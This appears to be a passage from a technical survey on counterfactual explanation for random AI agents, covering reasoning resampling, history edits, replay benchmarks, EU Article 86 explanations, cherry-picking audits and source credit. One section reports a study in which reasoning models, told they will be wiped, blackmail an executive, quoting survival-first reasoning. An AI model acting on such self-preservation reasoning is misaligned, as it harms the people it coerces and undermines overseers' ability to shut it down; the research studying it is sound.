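A developer could control for luck by redrawing the step three times without any correction and comparing the success rates with and without it. Even then, a successful correction shows where someone could have stepped in, which may not be where the run went wrong, because a later step can make up for an earlier mistake.

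### Resampling a model's reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each sentence can count as a step. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence in place and 100 in which the model wrote a replacement. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original, and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed.

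Because the model redraws its later sentences in both sets, an irrelevant early sentence is not credited with what happens afterwards. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had the largest effects, and calculations had smaller ones. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model and demanded an immediate answer, calculations seemed to matter most. Both results make sense because a calculation changes what the model would answer at that moment, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the calculation anyway.

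The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations per sentence takes more than 14,000 per solution. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* uses less computation by predicting each sentence's importance from the model's internal activations, but someone who can only run the model can't use this method.

A model may also repeat an idea after an investigator has removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed the idea again each time it came back and counted the removals. In their scenario, a company's AI agent reads emails and learns that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 runs that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

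Sentences about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four removals, and the models' choices hardly changed without them. Sentences that planned the blackmail had much larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival was probably a rationalisation, though they do not claim that the models had no drive to preserve themselves.

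The result for survival is more convincing than the one for planning. To measure an idea's effect, Macar and colleagues used only continuations in which the idea never came back. A continuation that never again mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever caused the change, so this selection makes planning look more important than it is. Whether a continuation mentions survival has no such obvious link to whether it ends in a threat.

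Macar and colleagues also found that the source of an inserted sentence matters. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The handwritten text often fitted the surrounding reasoning badly, and the models ignored it or soon overrode it. If a developer inserts a handwritten sentence and sees no change, the idea it expresses may still be relevant.

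### Editing the agent's history

An agent's history, its record of what has already happened, can also cause a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on part of the history should change only that part and let the agent continue from the same state. They distinguish four kinds of edit.

A *healed history* is a record of the run in which the agent's earlier mistakes have been corrected. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up a number at each turn and add it to a running total. They then replaced the record of earlier turns with one that had a chosen share of errors. Even with a fully healed history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the record, except in models that reason before answering.

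A *provenance swap* changes who appears to have written a passage without changing its words. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) copied a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, from a model's own reasoning and presented the copy as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. In most of the 12 combinations of model and task, this raised the share of cases in which the model explicitly rejected the claim, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected false arithmetic in its own reasoning, but rejected it 87% of the time when it was presented as a memory. However, the original claim also stayed in the reasoning, so part of the increase may come from repetition. Chen and colleagues also note that models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so more explicit corrections did not mean more correct answers.

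A *placebo history* has the same length as the real one but different content. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues with a repeated game in which players can cooperate or not. Replacing nearly all of an 80-round history with invented rounds of cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%. The history's length stayed the same, so it cannot explain the model's low cooperation rate before the change.

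An *injection* adds something to the run, such as an error, an outdated value or a summary. Long-running agents often replace old messages with a summary to save space. Min and colleagues studied 590 points where this happened, comparing continuations from the new summary with continuations from a fuller record. The gap on their measure of the extra burden on the agent grew from 0.13 after one action to 0.51 after five.

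All four edits change what the agent sees but not the world. If the refund agent has already sent money to the wrong customer, deleting that step from its history does not bring the money back, and the agent continues from a situation that could never have arisen. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the developer has to go back to before it happened or repair both the history and the world. Another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite shows how much the state of the world can matter. Coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the software, and 36.5% when they had to build on what earlier fixes had left behind.

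### Total and direct effects

Redrawing a step measures its total effect, including everything it changes later. A direct effect leaves out what passes through certain later steps. Suppose the refund agent checks the customer's account whenever the customer says "I have been a customer for ten years", and never otherwise. The sentence could persuade the agent directly, or by leading it to find a good order history.

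The developer can separate these effects by deleting the sentence but still giving the agent the result of the account check. If the agent approves 30% of the time with neither the sentence nor the check, 60% with only the check, and 80% with both, the check accounts for 30 percentage points and the sentence itself for 20.

Direct effects do not always call for shared random draws, though *Causal Agent Replay* treats them as if they do. In the refund example, the developer can take the account check from one run and use it in another, because the draws that affected the check have no influence on the later decision. If an outage could affect both the check and the decision, the developer would have to carry the outage over too.

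| Question | Are shared draws needed? |
|---|---|
| How much does a step change the chance of the outcome, including through later steps? | No, but they can save runs |
| How much does it change that chance if later steps are set to stated values? | No |
| How much of its average effect bypasses the later steps? | Only if an unrecorded chance event affects both those steps and the outcome |
| Would this particular run have ended differently? | Yes; without them, the rates usually give only bounds |

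Macar and colleagues measured how a hint affects a model's answer through the reasoning the model writes, without reusing random draws between runs. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 reasoning chains that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and generated 100 continuations. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, so no single step was decisive.

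With access to the model's internals, an investigator can also try to block a direct effect. Bogdan and colleagues prevented later text from drawing on a chosen sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed. The results agreed only modestly with resampling (an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is to be expected, because resampling also captures indirect effects.

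### What shared draws add in a wildfire

When an effect is small, using the same random draws in the runs being compared can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator in which eight agents (ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a randomly spreading fire. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with the same random events. For example, an agent's credit for putting water on a cell is the amount of burning the water prevents in the next step.

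Moghaddasi calculated this credit at 32 moments for all eight agents, using 256 pairs of replays each time. In one version, the fire had the same random draws with and without the agent's action, and in the other, the draws were independent. The variance of the credit was 934 times larger with independent draws, so an investigator would need about 934 times as many pairs to estimate the average equally well. In this simulator, fighting the fire can never increase the burning, and credit with shared draws was never negative. With independent draws, 46.9% of the individual results were negative, as if the agent had made the fire worse, because these results mostly reflect which of the two fires happened to spread faster.

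The advantage of shared draws shrinks over longer periods, as it does with longer texts. When Moghaddasi replayed each of an agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode, with 16 sets of shared draws, the noise was about as large as the credit. In one case Moghaddasi tried 256 replays per action, and there was still too much noise to rank the actions reliably.

Predicting the outcome was a less accurate way to credit individual actions than replaying it. Moghaddasi tested four neural networks that explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's total reward, but their estimates of the credit due to individual actions were 9 to 42 times too large. One action changes the total so little that a small error in predicting the total can be a huge error in the credit. Methods that predict what would have followed a changed step, as CausalFlow often does, could have the same problem.

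### Dividing an effect among several agents

When several agents act in turn, one agent's action also changes what the others do. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulation in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. In one run the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and chosen a different treatment, the patient would have had an estimated 82% chance of recovering.

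Triantafyllou and colleagues divide this effect in two stages. They first let the clinician and the AI take the later actions they would have taken after the other treatment, without letting that treatment affect the patient directly. This gives a success rate of 37.4%. Letting the treatment affect the patient as well adds the remaining 44.6 points. They then use Shapley values to assign about 22 of the 37.4 points to the AI and 16 to the clinician. They suggest this could matter for blame, because a clinician who is new to the system may be able to predict how a patient will respond to a drug but not how the AI will.

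The division between the patient and the later decisions depends on the order of the stages. If the treatment affected the patient first and the later actions changed second, the two parts would still add up to 82 points, but their sizes would usually be different. Shapley values avoid this dependence on order in the division between the clinician and the AI, but Triantafyllou and colleagues do not use them for the first division.

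Unlike the average effects above, all these figures describe one particular run, so they depend on its random draws. Triantafyllou and colleagues infer the draws from the recorded run by assuming what amounts to inverse-transform sampling, which gives answers that depend on the order in which the outcomes are listed. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest using bounds instead, although the shares might then no longer add up to the total.

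## Which explanation do affected people, auditors and developers need?

The bounds and replays described so far address different questions, and which question matters depends on how someone plans to use the explanation. A refused loan applicant, an auditor checking the lender and a developer repairing the lender's software may all ask why the agent refused, but an answer that helps one can mislead another.

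### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Suppose a lender uses a language-model agent to decide on loans, and one applicant's form shows a year out of work. The agent approves this application in 40% of runs. If the form showed no gap, the agent would approve it in 70%. The agent has refused the loan, and the applicant asks why.

The European Union's AI Act gives some people a legal right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Annex III of the Act lists the relevant systems, including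 some used in employment, education and access to essential services. A lender's agent would probably qualify, but the shop's refund agent would not.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). However, a July amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, without changing Article 86 itself. The natural reading is that the right already exists, but no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III before December 2027. Even then, the Act will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

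Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of consumer groups, describes the case of a woman who wanted a phone contract but was judged financially unreliable by an algorithm. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. BEUC argues that explanations under Article 86 should meet the same standard, so that people can recognise when their rights have been violated and decide whether to complain.

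Article 86 does not mention chance. It refers to "the decision taken", which suggests a single-run explanation, but approval rates can describe the system's general role in the procedure. Whether a change in probability also explains one decision depends on how large the change is. The employment gap doubles the chance of refusal, from 30% to 60%, so the bounds for a single decision imply that between 50% and 100% of refusals with the gap depended on it. The lender can therefore say that the gap was at least as likely as not to have made the difference, but not that the applicant would have got the loan without it. If removing the gap raised the approval rate only from 40% to 45%, the range would be 8% to 75%, and the lender could learn very little about this refusal from the rates.

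The lender should also disclose that the agent would have approved the same form four times in ten. Chance is arguably one of the main factors in this decision, and an explanation that names only the employment gap leaves it out. An applicant who knew about the role of chance could ask for another run or complain that a loan should not depend on luck.

If the lender stored the random draws, it can replay the run without the gap. The result is the most direct answer to "why did you refuse me?", but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should do next. Even if the replay ends in approval, an applicant who reapplies without the gap will still be refused three times in ten.

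The two definitions can also disagree about discrimination. Suppose the agent approves another application half the time, whether the form gives the applicant's sex as male or female. A replay might still show that a woman it refused would have been approved as a man. Concluding that the agent treats women worse would be misleading, because she would have had the same chance of approval as a man. Approval rates are the better test here, as long as the lender measures them on her own application, because an average over many applicants could hide a bias against women in some cases and against men in others.

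### Checking an explanation that someone else reports

An auditor has to consider whether the lender chose a flattering explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob refuses. He tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned up to 10,000 more and worked for two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so he should have reported the second one.

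Their definition of cherry-picking starts with every explanation that the declared models and search methods could produce for a case. A declared rule, such as "fewest changes", ranks these explanations, and a provider that reports any but the top one is cherry-picking. If a method is random, each seed counts as a separate method, so trying more seeds gives the provider more explanations to choose from.

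Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could detect this, using census records and DiCE, a program that swaps in values from other people's records until the prediction changes. Bob secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. What the auditor could find out depended on the access Bob gave:

- *Code, seeds and ranking rule.* When Bob claimed to report the closest of ten explanations, rerunning his code exposed him, because some of those he reported were not the closest. When he claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, there were many ties, and the first ten cases looked honest. Among the first 100 cases, eight gave him away.
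- *Code without the seeds.* The auditor has to judge whether the explanations look unusually poor. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the explanations produced under the ban changed *fewer* features on average, so they looked better than the honest ones.
- *Explanations only.* Detection is practically impossible unless the auditor knows something about the model. If Bob claims to use a simple linear model, for example, but his explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, they cannot all have come from that model.

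Even the fullest access leaves a loophole, because Bob can look at all the explanations before he declares a ranking rule. If the explanation with the fewest changes involves gender, he can declare that he ranks by distance instead, and his code will reproduce exactly what he reported.

The seeds in these experiments affected how the model was trained and how DiCE searched. Once trained, the model always gave the same answer to the same input. An agent that acts at random gives a dishonest provider another choice, namely which run to show. Suppose the lender must support its explanation with one run of an edited application. It can try several seeds and show the run it likes best:

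| Seeds tried | Chance that at least one run makes the employment gap look irrelevant | Chance that at least one run makes a useless edit look decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 66% | 78% |
| 10 | 97% | 99% |

An auditor who reruns the disclosed seed will get the same result each time, so reproducing the run doesn't protect against selective reporting. Reporting rates helps much more. If the lender runs the edited application in ten batches of 100 and reports only the batch with the fewest approvals, the reported rate will be about 63% on average instead of 70%. The effect of the gap then looks like 23 points instead of 30, which is misleading but still leaves the effect clearly visible.

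Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose all settings, seeds and computing budgets, and that someone other than the provider decide which seeds to use. For instance, a regulator could fix a set of seeds in advance or require results averaged over many seeds. They also want each industry to agree on standard methods and ranking rules, because an auditor can confirm that a reported run happened but not whether the provider left out others.

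A fixed-seed explanation has to use the random draws from the original run, not a seed chosen later. The lender therefore has to record those draws when it makes the decision, ideally with a third party. Before testing any edits, the auditor can replay the original application and check that it ends in the recorded refusal. The lender should also declare in advance how it matches draws to events after an edit, because a different matching rule can change the answer.

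### Stating what an explanation allows people to conclude

An accurate explanation can still mislead people who read too much into it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that tells a 32-year-old applicant she would get a loan if her account balance were $14,000 instead of $4,000. Her plan to save the money over two years assumes that a balance above $14,000 would work too, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people similar advice. With a complex model, all of these assumptions can be false.

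Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if it still works when the suggested values vary within some range, and stable around the input if the same change also works for similar applicants. They prove that a counterfactual gives reliable information about how the model behaves if and only if it has at least one of these properties.

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an explanation card, which lists the conclusions that are safe to draw. Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit records and advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might. They suggest that the cards could help organisations comply with Article 86, but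 have not yet tested whether people understand them.

The method treats the model as a fixed function with a threshold, so a card for a random agent would need more information. The lender's card might read: "We ran your application 100 times and approved it 40 times. Without the employment gap, we approved it 70 times. If you apply again, the decision may differ even if nothing has changed." The stable range would become the range within which the approval rate stays above a stated level. Such a range is easy to describe for savings or age, but much harder for the wording of a message, where the provider could only list the rewordings it had tried. Because the provider writes the card, it can still choose which of several stable explanations to show.

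### Reproducing a failure and preventing it

A developer may want to reproduce a failure to study it, or to stop it from happening again. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) show in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* that these goals need different explanations. In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track, and the car hits obstacle 6.

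A *sufficient explanation* is an irreducible set of obstacles that would cause the same crash on an otherwise empty track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form such a set, since 3 and 5 affect the car's path before it reaches 6. Obstacles 1, 5 and 6 form another.

A *necessary explanation* is an irreducible set of obstacles whose removal from the full track prevents that crash, as in the standard definition of a counterfactual explanation. Removing obstacle 3 is not enough, because 1, 5 and 6 still cause the crash. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, although these two alone would not cause it. Removing obstacle 6 would obviously prevent it too, so Yaacov and colleagues exclude that explanation as uninteresting. The definition requires only that the original crash doesn't happen, so a developer should check that the car doesn't hit something else instead.

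To find a necessary explanation, the algorithm tries removing 50 random sets of obstacles and ranks each obstacle by the size of the smallest successful set it belonged to. It then removes obstacles in that order until the crash disappears, and puts back any that made no difference. On one narrow track with 15 obstacles, this took an average of 161 simulated drives, compared with 442 for an exhaustive search. The saving was much smaller in a more realistic simulator, where one case took 324 drives instead of 340.

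Knowing which obstacles matter also helps to find small changes that would avoid a crash. Yaacov and colleagues searched for such changes in 400 drives by altering obstacles in a necessary explanation. On a narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average size of the change was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF, an earlier method, and 1.03 for random search.

All of this assumes that the surroundings are the only thing that varies, so driving the same track twice gives the same result and one drive settles each question. If the car or its surroundings also behave at random, the definitions need probabilities. Let V be the set of all obstacles, and F(S) the probability of the original crash over fresh draws when only the obstacles in S are present. Then

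- S is sufficient at level a if F(S) ≥ a, and F(S′) < a for every proper subset S′ of S.
- N is necessary at level b if F(V without N) ≤ b, and F(V without N′) > b for every proper subset N′ of N.

Suppose obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone lead to the crash in 45% of drives, and removing 1 and 3 from the full track lowers the crash rate from 60% to 10%. Then 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash if it must happen in at least 40% of drives, but not if it must happen in at least 50%. Removing 1 and 3 is enough to prevent the crash if it may happen in at most 20% of drives, but not if the limit is 5%. The fixed-seed versions depend instead on whether the crash happens under the recorded draws.

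Stored draws are most useful for reproducing a rare failure. If a crash happens in 2% of drives, a developer needs about 150 fresh drives for a 95% chance of seeing it again, but only one with the original draws. Stored draws are a poor guide to whether a repair works. If the developer removes an irrelevant obstacle and this shifts the random numbers for everything that follows, the crash will disappear 98% of the time, and the developer may ship a repair that does nothing. Even if every draw is matched correctly, a repair that prevents this crash may not prevent crashes under other draws. To show that a repair has cut the rate from 2% to below 0.2%, the developer needs about 1,500 fresh drives without a crash.

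The search also grows from 161 drives to 16,100 if each check takes 100 drives instead of one. The algorithm's guarantee no longer holds, because some measured rates will fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

### Crediting a source

Agents often consult documents before they answer, and an author may want to know whether an answer owes anything to their work. *Counterfactual credit attribution*, which Livni and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a formal standard for this. The model returns a list of the documents it credits along with each answer. Consider only the answers that do not credit a certain document. Their distribution should be close to the distribution of answers the model would give if the document were missing. In symbols, if P and Q are these two distributions, then for every set of possible answers E,

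P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E) + δ, and the same with P and Q swapped.

When ε and δ are both 0, the distributions must be identical. This is an interventional definition, since it compares probabilities over fresh draws.

Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, show that language models cannot meet the standard simply by giving proper credit for each token. Their counterexample has one document and a model that writes two tokens, each "a" or "b". The document has no influence on the first token. If the first token is "a", the second is always "b" without the document. With the document, it is "a" half the time, and the model then credits the document. If the first token is "b", the second is always "a", and the model credits the document whenever it has it. If the chance that the first token is "a" is set to 1%, the results are:

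| Text | With the document | Does the model credit it? | Without the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5% | Yes | 0% |
| ab | 0.5% | No | 1% |
| ba | 99% | Yes | 99% |

Each step meets the standard perfectly. After "a", the uncredited second token is always "b", as it would be without the document. After "b", the model always gives credit, and the standard exempts such cases. But the only complete text without credit is "ab", which the model would write just 1% of the time without the document, so the whole text badly fails the standard. Text without credit always starts with "a", even though the document did not affect that token.

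Cohen and Zhang also consider adding credit to an existing model from outside, without changing what it writes. They prove that for some models, the number of queries this takes roughly doubles with each extra token, unless the system gives far more credit than necessary. This holds even if queries return exact token probabilities, so an auditor who sees only text would do no better. The proof covers the worst case with δ = 0 and requires the distribution of texts to stay exactly the same, so approximate methods may need fewer queries for ordinary models.

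An author may ask whether one particular answer depended on their article, and the approval-rate bounds apply directly to this narrower question. Suppose an agent quotes an unusual figure in 30% of its answers when it has the article and in 0.1% when it does not. At least 99.6% of the answers that quote the figure depended on the article, whatever the coupling. If the agent makes a common remark in 30% of answers with the article and 25% without it, the share of those remarks that depended on the article could be from 17% to 100%. Fresh runs can therefore almost settle who deserves credit for distinctive material, but for commonplace material the answer depends on how the random draws are coupled.

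### Testing an agent's account of itself

A customer could also ask the refund agent to explain its decision. Suppose it replies that it would have refused the refund if the customer had not mentioned the ten years. An investigator can delete that sentence and rerun the agent, but a single rerun is weak evidence of the deletion's effect, and equally weak evidence of whether the agent's explanation is correct.

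If a test checks each of many such accounts with a single rerun, an agent that always names an edit like this one would score about 70%, and an agent that always names a useless edit, such as a new greeting, would score 20%. The investigator therefore has to subtract the refusal rate on the unedited message before using either score to measure honesty. Running the test at temperature zero would avoid this problem, but it would test a different agent.

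Asking the agent for a rate, such as how often it would approve the message without the sentence, and comparing its answer with many fresh runs is fairer. The investigator should ask more than once, because the agent's answer is also random and may vary between samples.

The agent normally cannot verify the single-run claim. A language model receives the text of a conversation but not the random numbers that chose its tokens, so it cannot determine what the same draws would have produced from another message. Its account can be no better than an estimate from the approval rates, and the Qwen3-8B experiment by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that another model may estimate those rates just as well.
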